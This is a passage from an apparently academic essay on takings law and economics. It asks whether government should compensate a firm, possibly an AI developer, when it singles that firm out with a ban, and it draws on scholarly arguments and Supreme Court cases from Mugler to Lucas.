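Kaplow opposed compensation, and he thought it could be efficient to make a firm pay for past harm as well when regulators discover that its product was dangerous all along. Otherwise firms would have reason to worry only about harm that happens after regulators notice. He also thought that if government does give relief, money is often better than an exemption for existing producers. An exempt firm can keep selling the dangerous product, and may even profit from the ban, which keeps new competitors out.

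In the 2003 article, Kaplow said that readers had sometimes taken his earlier work too far, partly because of his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness". Much of his analysis assumes that the government's underlying policies are good. If the government bans a useful product, discouraging firms from making it does harm.

### One firm and one government

Kaplow's argument depends on investors being able to spread or insure their losses. Spreading works well when only one firm is at risk. A pension fund divided equally among 200 companies loses 0.5% of its money if the government destroys one of them. It would lose far more if the government closed a whole industry in which it had invested heavily. Diversified shareholders can therefore absorb a targeted order more easily than a general one, although founders and employees may have most of their wealth in the firm.

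But spreading a loss does not reduce the total that investors lose to an unjustified ban. The project with a 5% chance of a justified ban and a 30% chance of an unjustified one still has an expected return of $7.8 billion, so the pension fund will not put $10 billion into it, however many other shares it owns. Kaplow convincingly answers the concern about risk, but not the argument that opportunistic governments deter good projects.

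Insurance is less promising. Insurers normally estimate risk from many similar events, but there may be no earlier order against a comparable firm. Kaplow thought firms would rarely know much more than insurers about their risk from a legal change, because most laws apply uniformly and insurers can study them. Both reasons are weaker when an order covers one firm. Kaplow recognised that makers of hazardous products may know about hidden dangers that insurers cannot see. An insurer would have good reason to be suspicious if a firm suddenly wanted $12 billion of cover against being closed.

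Miceli and Segerson noted that Kaplow did not try to explain why private insurance against takings is unavailable. Insurance against land seizure may be missing because owners don't need it when government already pays them. That is a poor explanation for the lack of insurance against regulatory losses, since government leaves most of those unpaid.

If firms cannot insure, there may be a case for more moderate legal changes, which is a different remedy from compensation. Steven Shavell argued that when the people subject to a law dislike risk, legal change should go less far than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits suggests. For example, a regulator might limit a product's sale even when that comparison slightly favours a complete ban.

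Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, concluded that the compensation rule does not affect how much owners invest, which would make much of the dispute irrelevant. In Miceli's analysis, owners also pay for compensation through taxes on their property. Suppose every owner faces a 30% chance of a taking and expects full payment. An owner who adds $1 million of value expects $300,000 more in compensation but also pays $300,000 more in tax, which cancels the gain.

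They do not cancel out when only one firm is at risk. If the firm in the example paid 1% of the taxes that would fund its compensation, it would contribute $36 million towards an expected payment of $3.6 billion, and other taxpayers would provide the rest. Overinvestment is therefore a bigger worry when government promises to compensate one identifiable firm than when it promises to compensate everybody.

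Kaplow acknowledged that abuse of power is a greater worry than usual when government takes the assets of an individual or small group, and thought this might explain why the Constitution requires payment for takings. He also warned that people are unlikely to believe a government that seizes all capital once and promises never to do it again. It is useful for investors to learn to avoid dangerous assets, but harmful for them to avoid owning anything that government might want.

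Investors could draw either lesson from an order against one firm. If officials explain the danger and would act the same way against any firm with that product, investors have reason to avoid the product. If the order looks like punishment for a political dispute or a favour to a rival, investors learn nothing useful about safety, and it makes sense for them to invest somewhere else.

### How serious is the overinvestment problem?

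*Uncompensated Takings* argues that Kaplow and others have exaggerated moral hazard, the danger that compensation will encourage owners to invest too much. Owners waste money this way only if they make an expensive improvement that was not worth making given the risk of a taking, and government then takes it. Most owners make few large improvements, and government takes very little property. The article also points out that critics of compensation offer few real examples.

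It also argues that owners can rarely estimate the risk precisely enough for it to change their decisions. Suppose an improvement costs $4,000 and will be worth $5,000 unless government takes the land. It is worth making if the chance of a taking is 15% but not if the chance is 25%. Few landowners could tell a 15% risk from a 25% risk, so removing compensation would not lead them to make better decisions. A business that expected to lose its site would usually prefer to build elsewhere, because compensation does not normally cover profits lost while rebuilding.

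These answers are good for land but weaker for a firm whose product regulators are already investigating. The firm's executives may meet the regulators every month and have test results that nobody else has seen. They may not know whether the chance of a ban is 15% or 25%, but they should be able to estimate it better than a homeowner can estimate the chance of a future highway. A firm also can't escape a national ban on its product by moving to another site in the country.

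*Uncompensated Takings* is more persuasive about the drawbacks of private insurance. Government can spread losses across all taxpayers, while each insurer has a smaller pool of customers and could fail. Insurers would have to monitor official statements and plans continually to estimate the risk, and they would have a strong incentive to lobby against takings, including useful ones. The small pool and the possibility of insurer failure would be especially serious problems for a single multibillion-dollar risk.

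The article's main objection to Kaplow, however, is moral. If a customer walks out of a shop with a carton of milk and the shopkeeper's insurer covers the full loss, the customer still hasn't paid for the milk. Similarly, the article argues, the community that benefits from taking property owes its owner payment, even if an insurer has covered the owner's loss.

The comparison works less well for a product ban, because the public gets more safety but not the product. *Uncompensated Takings* also distinguishes losses that produce a public benefit, such as the burden on conscripts who make an army larger, from side effects, such as the business that shops lose when a new road bypasses them. A shutdown order has features of both. The firm has to stop operating for the public to be safer, but its lost revenue does nothing for safety. The article limits its argument to seizures of tangible property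 and leaves regulatory takings to later work.

### Evidence on how people react

In *Property's Morale*, Davidson (2011) questioned the psychology behind Michelman's demoralization costs. Owners may fear changes in the law, but Davidson argued that people also become anxious when the law does not respond to new threats. After the financial crisis, for example, ordinary investors withdrew from the stock market and people hesitated to buy houses, partly because they feared further shocks.

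Davidson called the confidence that people gain from a responsive legal system "morale benefits". On this view, closing a dangerous business could encourage investment elsewhere, if people come to trust that regulators will stop one bad product from ruining a whole market. Davidson drew on research into risk aversion, fair procedures and exclusion, but none of it shows whether the benefits exceed the demoralization. His argument also does little to justify arbitrary action by officials, because in his account, people want law to adjust through a fair process.

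The most direct experiment on reactions to takings concerns homes. In *Eminent Domain and the Psychology of Property Rights*, Nadler and Diamond (2008) investigated why the *Kelo* decision caused such outrage. Around 80% to 90% of the public disapproved of it, with little difference between political parties or income groups, even though the owners were entitled to compensation.

In their first experiment, 568 online volunteers imagined owning a house worth $200,000. The county wanted the land and offered a very similar house nearby, also worth $200,000, plus moving expenses. If they refused, the county could force a sale for $200,000 in cash. The researchers varied whether the family had owned the property for two years or 100, and whether the county planned a children's hospital, a shopping mall or an unspecified use for the land.

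Only 19.3% accepted the offer of a new house without asking for more. About 36% wanted at least another $100,000, and 9.4% would not agree at any price. Those who were willing to trade asked for an average of $61,942 on top of the new house, or 31% of its value. Some of this was for redecorating and the inconvenience of moving, so it doesn't measure attachment alone.

In two experiments, Nadler and Diamond found that long family ownership strongly affected people's willingness to sell, while the planned use had little effect on it. The planned use did affect whether people thought the taking was justified. People were much more comfortable with a hospital than with a mall, and they reacted to an unspecified plan almost as they did to a mall.

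These results support Michelman's view that people experience takings as more than a financial loss. They also suggest that payment at market value may leave much of the distress in place, which weakens the case for paying as a way to prevent demoralization. But the participants imagined losing a home, and the county offered all of them something in return, so the experiment does not measure how people react when government closes a company and pays nothing. Shareholders who bought their shares last year probably feel much less attachment than a family that has lived in a house for a century.

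The reaction to the unspecified plan may be more relevant to targeted orders. If people distrust a government that will not state the purpose of a taking, they may also distrust one that closes a single firm for reasons it keeps secret. That would be a reason to publish the evidence for an order, whether or not the government compensates the firm.

### Evidence on what governments and owners do

If officials ignore costs that government does not have to pay, requiring it to pay should change their decisions. However, a 2016 study by Ronit Levine-Schnur and Gideon Parchomovsky, which *Uncompensated Takings* cites, supports the view that officials respond more to political concerns than to the cost of compensation. Other scholars think that local governments are more sensitive to cost than national ones. If so, a duty to pay would restrain national governments least, although they are the most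 likely to issue orders against large technology or energy companies.

An older study points the other way. Kaplow cites 1979 research by Joseph Cordes and Burton Weisbrod, who found that federal highway money tended to shift towards states with lower compensation requirements. This suggests that a duty to pay reduces government activity. But the study does not show whether the unbuilt roads would have been worth their cost, so the finding is consistent with both the theory that compensation prevents waste and the theory that it makes government too cautious.

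There is better evidence that owners act in advance when they fear an uncompensated restriction. Miceli and Segerson cite a 2003 study by Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael, who examined more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. American law restricts logging where endangered species live, and the red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines. Lueck and Michael found that owners were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, when woodpeckers lived nearby. The owners seem to have logged early to avoid a restriction, as the theory predicts.

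The study concerns a general rule rather than an order against one owner, but its logic also applies to a firm that expects to be singled out. The study also complicates the claim that refusing to pay simply deters investment. The forest owners harvested early instead of abandoning their land, and this destroyed the habitat that the law was meant to protect.

Property prices are another possible source of evidence, since buyers should pay less for something that government may take. Sebastien Gay and Nadia Nasser-Ghodsi have studied this for eminent domain. *Testing the Value of Eminent Domain*, a response to their work, explains that the possibility of takings can both lower and raise prices, because buyers may discount the property at risk but pay a premium for what the community gains. A fall in one company's share price after a shutdown order would also be hard to interpret, because it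 could reflect either fear of arbitrary government or the news that the product was dangerous. A researcher could separate the two by checking whether investors also withdrew from firms whose products did not share the danger.

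## Do a few large firms need this protection?

Many arguments for compensation assume that a firm facing a targeted order can do little to stop it. Some scholars think a majority can easily exploit a lone owner, but others think small groups with a lot at stake usually get their way, so the public needs protection from them.

The arguments apply differently to different firms, so this section tests them on two hypothetical ones. The small firm has 60 employees, no lobbyists and one unpopular product worth $50 million. The large firm has a product worth $12 billion and a big lobbying team, but its chief executive has fallen out with the president, which resembles the government's conflict with Anthropic.

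### Owners without allies

In *Just Compensation and Just Politics*, Levmore (1990) based the case for payment on the risk that majorities will mistreat minorities. In one example, quoted in *The Hidden Function of Takings Compensation* (Bell and Parchomovsky 2010), a community's landowners band together to take one neighbour's land for their own enjoyment. Levmore called this "gang law". He thought it especially unfair when any other plot would have done as well, and he feared that the community would too often choose the neighbour who was "most different or most nonconforming".

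A group that is always active in politics, such as dairy farmers, can lose on one bill and get something in return for its support on the next. An owner whom government burdens only once has no lasting coalition and little to trade. Levmore therefore looked at the size and political power of the group that bears the loss. He would require compensation for price controls on a single business, but not for controls on a whole industry that still allow a minimal return, because most of the people affected by industry-wide controls have a voice in politics.

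Treanor reached a related view through history. If the founders protected physical possession because they expected the political process to leave its owners unprotected, courts today could ask whom that process is likely to leave unprotected now. Judges would then give less weight to whether government had occupied a firm's premises and more to whether the firm had a fair chance to defend itself politically. Treanor acknowledged that this would depart dramatically from current law.

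Both arguments apply well to the small firm. No politician will lose an election for closing it, and no other company has much reason to defend it. The owners of the *Atlantic Star* were in a similar position when Congress stopped their ship from fishing.

Large firms seem to need this protection less, because they lobby Congress every year and have plenty to offer legislators in return. Levmore's distinction between one business and an industry is also less useful when the industry has only four members. A law that restricts all four treats competitors alike, but it still puts the whole cost on four owners.

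### Why small groups often win

The economist Mancur Olson argued that small, well-organised groups can gain at the expense of larger groups that are harder to organise. Farber (1992), in *Public Choice and Just Compensation*, applied this idea to takings. Owners who face a large loss are often a small, well-organised group, so they may get too much political protection.

Suppose a ban on the large firm's product would be worth $15 billion to a country of 300 million people, or $50 each. Hardly anyone will campaign for $50, especially when they can leave the work to others. The firm would lose $12 billion, so it will fight hard and may defeat a ban that would have made the country $3 billion better off.

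Lunney (2000) therefore concluded in *Takings, Efficiency, and Distributive Justice* that when the law requires too little compensation, the main risk is that government will take too little property. He wanted courts to require payment whenever government takes property from very few people to benefit very many. In the example, compensation would cost $40 a person, and the ban would still bring each person $50. The firm would have little reason to resist, and the remaining opponents would be taxpayers, who are as hard to organise as the people who benefit. On this view, compensation allows the public to obtain a restriction that the firm would otherwise have blocked.

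Farber had a similar concern but proposed a narrower test, under which government would pay for regulations that are functionally equivalent to acquiring land. A ban on selling a product would probably not qualify.

Lunney's example of compensation reducing opposition is the Century Freeway in Los Angeles, where officials promised the people in its path far more help than the Takings Clause required. If extra spending mainly provoked opposition from taxpayers, these promises should have made the road harder to build, but Lunney says they made it possible. The example is suggestive, but residents had also sued over the project, so it doesn't isolate the effect of money on lobbying.

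Lunney also observed that government does less about pollution, wetlands and beaches, where courts have refused to require compensation, than about roads and military equipment, where it pays. This comparison is weaker because road builders and arms manufacturers lobby for the spending, as Lunney acknowledged for roads, whereas there may be no supplier who profits from a ban on a product.

Takings cases also cannot show how often small groups block restrictions, because a firm that persuades officials to drop an order has nothing to sue over. The cases come from owners who failed to stop a restriction, such as Penn Central and the gold mining companies.

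### The cost of fighting

Lunney thought Michelman's formula left out an important cost because it treated owners as if they waited passively for the loss. In practice, owners hire lobbyists and lawyers beforehand and keep pressing for repeal afterwards.

An owner's spending to fight a restriction can change whether the government should pay compensation. Suppose demoralization costs are 8 and settlement costs are 10, so under Michelman's formula the government should refuse payment. If refusal would also lead the owner to spend 15 fighting the restriction, it costs 23 in total, compared with 10 for payment.

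In theory, a firm will spend up to the amount it stands to lose multiplied by the chance that spending will prevent the loss. It would therefore spend up to $600 million for a 5% chance of saving a $12 billion product, and it can try again when a new government takes office. Lunney cited a 1967 study of land condemnations in Nassau County, New York, that put the costs of the process at roughly 3% to 6%. At that rate, arranging $12 billion in compensation for the large firm would cost $360 million to $720 million.

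The calculation favours payment less than it appears to, because companies seem to spend far less on lobbying than the theoretical maximum and a new product is harder to value than a plot of land. A small firm has little money to oppose a restriction, so under Lunney's argument about opposition, government has little reason to compensate it, even though it has fewer ways to protect itself than a large firm.

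Payment may also silence useful opposition. Suppose the ban on the large firm's product is worth only $5 billion, or about $17 a person. Without compensation, the firm will fight the ban and should win. If the government promises $12 billion, the firm can stop fighting, and each taxpayer loses about $23 on balance, too little to provoke much protest. Officials also lose the critic who knows most about the product. Lunney expected payment to give legislators a more accurate picture of a measure's merits, but that requires someone who still has a reason to point out a bad measure.

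### Do officials care about the bill?

Compensation could still prevent the $5 billion ban if officials were reluctant to spend $12 billion on it. Daryl Levinson, a law professor, doubted that they would be in *Making Government Pay* (2000). A company that has to pay for the harm it causes earns less profit, which gives its owners a reason to stop. But officials don't keep the government's money, and they respond to votes. A large payment will influence them only if it loses them political support, so compensation may have little effect or an unpredictable one.

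Lunney drew a similar distinction between private and political actors, but he used it to argue for payment. He cared less about the government's budget than about who would oppose a measure. The two views are compatible, because a duty to pay might do little to make officials careful with money and still persuade an organised opponent to stop fighting the measure.

Fischel (1996) gives a reason to think that budgets do matter. He described the American military draft as a taking of men's labour for much less than full compensation, and argued that the draft led the government to use too much of it. If government uses more of something when it doesn't have to pay the full price, Levinson's doubt is overstated.

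The draft is an imperfect comparison, though. An army must pay soldiers' wages from its own budget every year. When someone wins a takings case against the United States, the money usually comes from a central fund for court judgments, so the agency that issued the order may not have to cut anything else.

Levinson is almost certainly right to doubt that compensating the small firm would make officials more careful. Compensation of $50 million comes to about 17 cents a person, which voters won't notice, though it would protect the owner from ruin. A $12 billion payment to the large firm would attract attention, and members of Congress would ask what the public had received for it. But a president who wanted to hurt the firm might not mind, since taxpayers would pay.

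### Threats against a powerful firm

Bell and Parchomovsky think the main function of compensation is to limit corruption. If politicians could take property without paying, they could make deals that moved wealth from people without influence to people with it. A duty to pay makes such deals less profitable.

The same reasoning applies to threats. If the government could close the large firm without compensation, the firm would give up almost $12 billion in favours, donations or policy concessions to avoid closure. If it were certain to receive $12 billion promptly, it would give up nothing. Bell and Parchomovsky consider promising more than the loss even worse for corruption. A firm that expected $15 billion for a $12 billion product would have reason to lobby for its own closure.

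Compensation weakens a threat only if the firm expects to be paid. If a restriction would cause a firm to lose $12 billion, and the firm thinks it has a 20% chance of recovering that amount in court, the claim is worth $2.4 billion and the firm still expects to lose $9.6 billion. Years of litigation reduce the claim's value further. A clear statutory promise would therefore protect the firm much better than the present law of regulatory takings.

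Large firms can be vulnerable to such threats even if they spend heavily on lobbying. Influence over legislators helps when a bill has to pass through committees, but much less when an official can quickly sign an order. Lunney accepted that officials who are insulated from political pressure may behave more like private buyers, and suggested that the military might do so when it acquires land. A large firm that has fallen out with the executive may then resemble Levmore's nonconforming neighbour.

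This makes it hard to reserve compensation for the weak. Hanoch Dagan, the law professor Lunney was replying to, would give extra protection to owners who bear a disproportionate burden, are unlikely to receive offsetting benefits in the long run, and lack political power. Dagan and Levmore both thought powerful owners could often get something in return through politics. The small firm would pass Dagan's test, but the large one probably would not.

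Lunney replied that a firm with the power to block a measure may still be unable to get paid for accepting it. If the large firm has insisted for months that its product is safe, it will lose credibility by offering to withdraw it for $12 billion. If legislators believe the product is safe, they have no reason to pay the firm to withdraw it. The more likely result is a compromise that weakens the measure enough for the firm to accept it.

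Courts would also struggle to measure power. Penn Central looked like a rich and well-connected owner, but it had filed for bankruptcy in June 1970, eight years before it lost in the Supreme Court. A large firm's influence might disappear after one election and return after the next. Lunney would ask only whether a few owners had lost property for the benefit of many people, because owners will not stop fighting restrictions unless the promise of payment is clear. The drawback is that taxpayers would also compensate firms that had already lost the political argument.

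### Taxpayers, shareholders and givings

Compensating the large firm would move an average of $40 from each person in the country to the firm's shareholders. Wealthy households own most shares, so this is an unattractive use of public money even if it makes a useful ban possible. The small firm's owners may be less wealthy, and paying them would cost very little.

Lunney responded by proposing to raise the money through progressive taxes, so that richer people contribute more. He also thought it unfair to make rich people who happened to own the affected property pay for a public benefit while equally rich people paid nothing. His response addresses fairness among the wealthy better than everyone else's complaint, because the government could have spent the same taxes on schools or hospitals.

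The complaint is stronger if the public helped create the value it must now pay for. Bell and Parchomovsky use the term *givings* for government acts that benefit particular owners, the reverse of takings. Examples include subsidies, tax breaks and rules that keep competitors out. Suppose such benefits account for $4 billion of the value of the large firm's $12 billion product. The public would then pay for that $4 billion twice if it paid full market value.

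American law already contains a limited version of this idea. In United States v. Fuller (1973), the Supreme Court held that when the government took a ranch, it did not have to pay for the value added by revocable permits to graze cattle on neighbouring federal land.

A general deduction for past favours would be harder to justify. An investor who bought shares last year paid a price that already reflected the subsidies, so the seller got the gain. Rivals may have received the same subsidies, and if government recovers them only from the firm it closes, it singles that firm out a second time. Deducting a benefit seems fairest when only that firm received it and government had clearly reserved the right to withdraw it.

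Rivals may gain from the order. Bell and Parchomovsky argue that changing owners' compensation cannot stop government from overusing eminent domain for private developers, because the developers still keep their gains, so they favour a separate charge on those who benefit. At Love Field, for example, taxpayers, rather than the airlines behind the deal, would have paid any award to the terminal's owners.

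If the large firm's rivals would gain $3 billion from its closure, charging them that amount would reduce the taxpayers' share to $9 billion. It would also remove the rivals' financial reason to lobby for the order. But officials would have to work out which new customers came to a rival because of the ban and which came because the rival had improved its product.

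## Does the danger of an activity remove the duty to pay?

The arguments about lobbying and power depend on the claim that a closed firm has lost something it was entitled to keep. A government that closes a dangerous business can deny that claim. Nobody has a right to harm other people, so an order that stops the harm takes nothing that belonged to the firm.

Suppose a product earns its maker profits worth $12 billion but will do $15 billion of damage to strangers. If all the victims could sue and collect, the business would be worthless. Paying the maker $12 billion to stop would treat its escape from liability as property, and the victims would help pay through their taxes. This is the strongest argument for refusing compensation, and it applies whether government closes one firm or a hundred. But the argument depends on the activity being harmful, and courts have often accepted much weaker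 evidence of harm.

### A brewery, a brickyard and a gravel pit

Peter Mugler spent $10,000 on a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877. Three years later the state's voters banned making and selling alcohol except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. The brewery was worth at most $2,500 for any other use.

In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Kansas owed the brewer Peter Mugler no compensation for its ban on making alcohol. The Court said that banning a use of property that valid legislation declares harmful to health, morals or safety is not a taking. It contrasted stopping a nuisance with taking "unoffending property" from "an innocent owner". Brewing was lawful when Mugler built his brewery, but Kansas had never promised to keep it lawful.

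A federal judge in Kansas had reached the opposite conclusion in *State of Kansas v. Walruff* (1886). He thought a law requiring a brewer to "Stop your manufacturing" inflicted a direct loss, which the public should in fairness pay for. He pointed to a factory in his own city where investors had put hundreds of thousands of dollars into making glucose, a sugar that some people considered unhealthy. Under Harlan's rule, a legislature that came to agree with them could close the factory without paying. The example is still a good one because almost any product has someone who thinks it is harmful.

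Mugler shared his loss with every other brewer in Kansas, but J. C. Hadacheck's brickyard in Los Angeles was one of only two in the district where the city banned brickmaking. He had bought the land in 1902, when it lay outside the city. He valued it at about $800,000 for making bricks and no more than $60,000 for anything else. That is a fall of 92.5%, although the Court later cited the case as a loss of 87.5%.

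In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), Hadacheck said that the city had drawn the boundaries of its ban to suppress his brickyard and one other and protect their competitors. Brickyards in more crowded districts stayed open, even though several hundred people had signed a petition against them. The U.S. Supreme Court found no support for his claim. Neighbours had sworn that the smoke and dust made them ill, and the Court said that the ban was not unlawful just because his business was the first to face one.

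The gravel pit in Hempstead, New York, was the town's only business of its kind. It had operated since 1927 and had become a 20-acre lake averaging 25 feet deep. The town grew around it until more than 2,200 homes and four schools stood within 3,500 feet. In 1958 the town banned digging below the water table, which ended the mining.

In *Town of Hempstead v. Goldblatt* (1961), the New York Court of Appeals upheld the ban by four votes to three, reasoning that a town need not wait for an accident. The dissenting judges thought the town was trying to drive out one lawful business. A fence already surrounded the pit, and the only recorded drowning there was in 1944, before the town required a fence. The town's lawyer did not claim that the pit was a nuisance.

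The U.S. Supreme Court also ruled for the town in Goldblatt v. Hempstead (1962). It called the evidence on whether the ban was reasonable "clearly indecisive", but ruled against the owners because they had to prove the ban unreasonable. It added that they had given no figure for their loss. According to the New York dissent, the trial judge had refused to admit their evidence of what they had invested. The owners therefore lost partly because they lacked evidence that the trial judge had excluded.

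### Who is harming whom?

Beer, brick smoke and a deep lake can all plausibly hurt people, but Virginia's red cedars were harmless by themselves. A fungus called cedar rust lives alternately on cedars and apple trees. It barely affects the cedars but ruins the apples. A 1914 law let the state order owners to cut down cedars within two miles of an orchard.

In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law without deciding whether the cedars were a nuisance. Justice Stone reasoned that Virginia had to choose which kind of tree to sacrifice, since doing nothing would also have been a choice, and that it could save the trees worth more to the public. The owners received $100 for the cost of removal but nothing for the loss of about 200 ornamental trees, which they said had lowered the value of their property by $5,000 to $7,000.

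*The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust* (Fischel 2004) recounts that cedars and their fungus were in America before European settlers. They caused little trouble until the late nineteenth century, when farmers began growing apples on a large scale, including varieties that caught the rust easily. The orchards therefore created the conflict at least as much as the cedars did.

Fischel still thought the decision correct, because people at the time widely accepted that the more valuable crop should prevail. Casper Miller, the lead plaintiff, had voted for the law as a state legislator. The law also included a compensation fund, financed by a tax on apple trees. But most cedars were worth more cut than standing, and opportunistic claims threatened to empty the fund, so the apple growers began to resist the claims. In neighbouring West Virginia, where courts did allow damages, the awards were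 tiny. Fischel concluded that assessing such losses would have cost far more than the losses were worth.

These are good reasons not to pay for wild cedars in a fence row, but poor ones when a firm has lost billions, because valuing its loss would cost little by comparison. Stone also relied on a comparison of values, but as Michelman objected, that does not determine who should bear the cost.

Michelman doubted that anyone could reliably separate preventing a harm from extracting a benefit. A ban on roadside billboards prevents the harm of ugliness and distraction, and it also gives drivers the benefit of safer and more attractive roads. Classifying the ban as one or the other requires a neutral standard of what the landowner was entitled to do, which is usually what the two sides disagree about.

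Michelman's objection is strongest where two lawful uses interfere with each other. It is much weaker when someone poisons a river, because nearly everyone accepts the standard the polluter has broken. A safety order against a new product can fall anywhere between these cases, and calling the product dangerous does not determine where it falls.

### How the Court narrowed the nuisance exception

Under what lawyers call the *nuisance exception*, government need not pay for stopping a harmful use of property. In ordinary law, a nuisance is a use of property that unreasonably interferes with other people's property or with the public. The exception came to cover much more than this. Justice Blackmun, dissenting in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), pointed out that Mugler's brewery had not been a nuisance under the common law, the law that judges develop case by case.

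In Keystone (1987), about the Pennsylvania law that made companies leave coal in the ground, the U.S. Supreme Court treated danger as an important consideration but did not rely on it alone. The majority described the mining as "akin to a public nuisance". It also noted that the companies had to leave less than 2% of their coal, about 27 million of 1.46 billion tons, and had not identified any mine that the law made unprofitable.

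The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Lucas*, which created the total wipeout rule. Justice Scalia agreed with Michelman's point, writing that the difference between preventing harm and conferring a benefit is often "in the eye of the beholder". A legislature could describe almost any restriction as preventing harm, so to avoid paying after a total wipeout, the state has to point to property or nuisance law that already barred the use.

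Scalia gave the example of a nuclear power plant that turns out to stand on an earthquake fault. The government may order the owner to remove it without paying, because on this view the use "was always unlawful" and the order only makes that explicit. To decide whether a use was a nuisance, a court considers how much harm it threatens, its social value, and how easily either side could avoid the harm. The owner's case is stronger if similar owners may continue the same use. This last factor gives a singled-out owner an argument that *Hadacheck* did not, but only after a total loss of the property's value.

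*Lucas* also did not overrule the older cases. Scalia distinguished them because none of those owners had claimed a total loss. And since the rule for total losses may not cover commercial goods, a firm that must withdraw a product will usually face the Penn Central test, under which the product's danger weighs heavily in the government's favor.

### Destroying property in an emergency

Government may also avoid payment under the doctrine of *public necessity*, even when the owner has done nothing harmful. On 31 December 1941, as Japanese forces approached Manila, the U.S. Army blew up several oil companies' terminals to keep them from the enemy. The government later paid for the fuel and transport equipment it had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals.

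In United States v. Caltex (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the government did not have to pay for the property it had destroyed. The majority relied on the old rule that in a sudden peril, such as a fire sweeping through a town, the government may destroy "the property of a few" to save many others. Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought the public should pay for property the government sacrificed for the common good.

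Part of the justification for not paying is that the owner was about to lose the property anyway. A house in the path of a fire is worth little, and the Japanese would have captured the terminals. This reasoning does not apply to an order against a firm whose product might cause a disaster in five years, because the firm would otherwise have kept earning. The government also has time to hear evidence and approve funds. Necessity would cover an order to switch off a machine that was already causing a disaster, but it becomes harder to invoke the longer the order lasts.

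### Contraband and national security

Government owes drug dealers nothing when it bans a new drug. Marien, in *TakeTok* (2024), a University of Chicago student comment, called this the *contraband exception*, under which government does not have to pay for property it properly outlaws. Marien acknowledged that the rule is largely circular, since no court has explained what makes a ban proper.

Marien considered a 2024 federal law that named TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and required ByteDance to sell the app or face a ban in the United States. TikTok argued that the law was a taking. Marien accepted that a ban would probably destroy all of the business's American value, but argued that the company had no reasonable expectation of avoiding a ban.

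Under this proposal, a court would consider contraband and national security when assessing investment-backed expectations, rather than treating them as separate exceptions. It would consider whether government had pursued the same aim before and whether the particular firm should have expected the method used. If a firm had weak expectations but suffered a total loss, the weak expectations would outweigh the loss.

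The approach explains several lower court rulings. A federal appeals court refused to compensate the owner of video poker machines that South Carolina had banned, partly because states had long regulated gambling heavily. Another found a taking when Massachusetts required tobacco companies to reveal their ingredients for possible publication, because the companies expected health rules but not the loss of their trade secrets. In Chang v. United States, petroleum engineers lost their contracts with a Libyan oil company because of American sanctions. The Federal Circuit rejected their claim because it was widely known that relations with Libya were getting worse when the engineers signed.

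Marien's argument is persuasive for a foreign-owned company, because governments have always restricted imports and foreign trade. It is weaker for a domestic firm selling to domestic customers. Americans who sign contracts in Libya choose to depend on relations between the two governments, but a firm in Ohio does not accept that risk just because officials later call its product a security matter. Marien also argued that a young industry should not escape regulation merely because nobody has regulated it before. That is reasonable, but it leaves investors in a new technology very little they can safely expect.

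To guard against pretexts, Marien would require the government to name its specific security concerns and explain how the ban addresses them. This condition is sensible, though courts seldom examine such explanations closely. In December 2024 a federal appeals court rejected TikTok's takings claim on narrower grounds, noting that ByteDance could sell the business and so had not necessarily lost everything.

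### Salmonella in the henhouse

Rose Acre Farms, one of the largest American egg producers, lost a claim over a much more ordinary danger. In the early 1990s, officials traced outbreaks of salmonella poisoning to three of its farms. Federal rules then stopped it from selling those farms' eggs in their shells until tests cleared the flocks. For about two years it had to sell many of the eggs for pasteurisation at a lower price.

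The Court of Federal Claims awarded the company about $5.4 million, but the Federal Circuit reversed in 2009. It put the eggs' loss of value at about 10.6%, which it did not consider severe, and held that the health purpose of the rules favoured the government under the character factor.

A 10.6% fall can hurt more than it appears to. If a dozen eggs sells for 60 cents and costs 56 cents to produce, the fall turns a profit of 4 cents into a loss of more than 2 cents. Most eggs from an infected flock are free of salmonella, so the rules held back many harmless ones. The result still seems fair because people had already fallen ill, officials had traced the illness to particular farms, and the company could sell its eggs again once the flocks passed. The rules also applied to any farm in the same position.

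### Danger that nobody has proved

Rose Acre's eggs had made people ill, but government often acts before anyone has been hurt, and the law makes this easy. Pennsylvania banned margarine in 1885, and a seller named Powell offered to prove that his was wholesome. In Powell v. Pennsylvania (1888), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the legislature could decide whether to suppress the whole business or only the harmful products. Goldblatt likewise put the burden of proof on the owner.

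Government has good reason to act before a danger is proven, since people may die while it waits for proof. But if the margarine was harmless, Powell gave up a lawful trade to protect the public from a risk that did not exist. The principle that nobody may harm others would not then justify leaving him unpaid, because he was not harming anyone. Refusing payment would need another justification, such as the cost of settling thousands of similar claims.

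### Danger discovered after the investment

The usual example of a danger discovered too late is Scalia's nuclear plant, which turns out to sit on an earthquake fault. The law here favours the government. Scalia accepted that "changed circumstances or new knowledge" may make a use unlawful that owners had long practised. But it is something of a fiction to say the plant was always unlawful if regulators approved the site before any geologist had found the fault.

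It seems fairer to ask who was better placed to discover the danger. A firm that ran the tests, or could have run them, should bear the loss, because a promise of payment would reward it for not looking. An AI developer that has warned of catastrophe can hardly call a restriction unforeseeable. The case for payment is stronger if nobody could have known of the danger, and stronger still if the danger came from other people's choices, as when a city spread towards a remote brickyard. The brickmaker had done nothing new, while the families who moved in gained from the closure and had probably paid less for their homes because of the smoke.

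### Careful firms and misuse by others

A firm may take every reasonable precaution and still sell something that others use to do harm. Blumm explained in *A Dozen Landmark Nuisance Cases and Their Environmental Significance* that nuisance law developed defences during industrialisation for businesses that suited their location or used the best available technology. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation reported that, under a 2010 appeals court ruling in *North Carolina, ex rel. Cooper v. Tennessee Valley Authority*, an activity cannot be a public nuisance if the federal government permits and extensively regulates it.

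A licence can therefore help a firm's claim, as evidence that the firm was not committing a nuisance, but it can also hurt the claim, because decisions like the one on the *Atlantic Star* treat a licence as a permission that government may withdraw.

The fact that other people's misuse caused the harm has rarely helped owners win compensation. In Kansas, the harm from brewing came from people drinking too much, and part of the risk at the gravel pit was that children would crawl under the fence. In Bennis v. Michigan (1996), a husband had used a car for sex with a prostitute, and the Supreme Court let Michigan confiscate it without compensating his innocent wife, who co-owned it.

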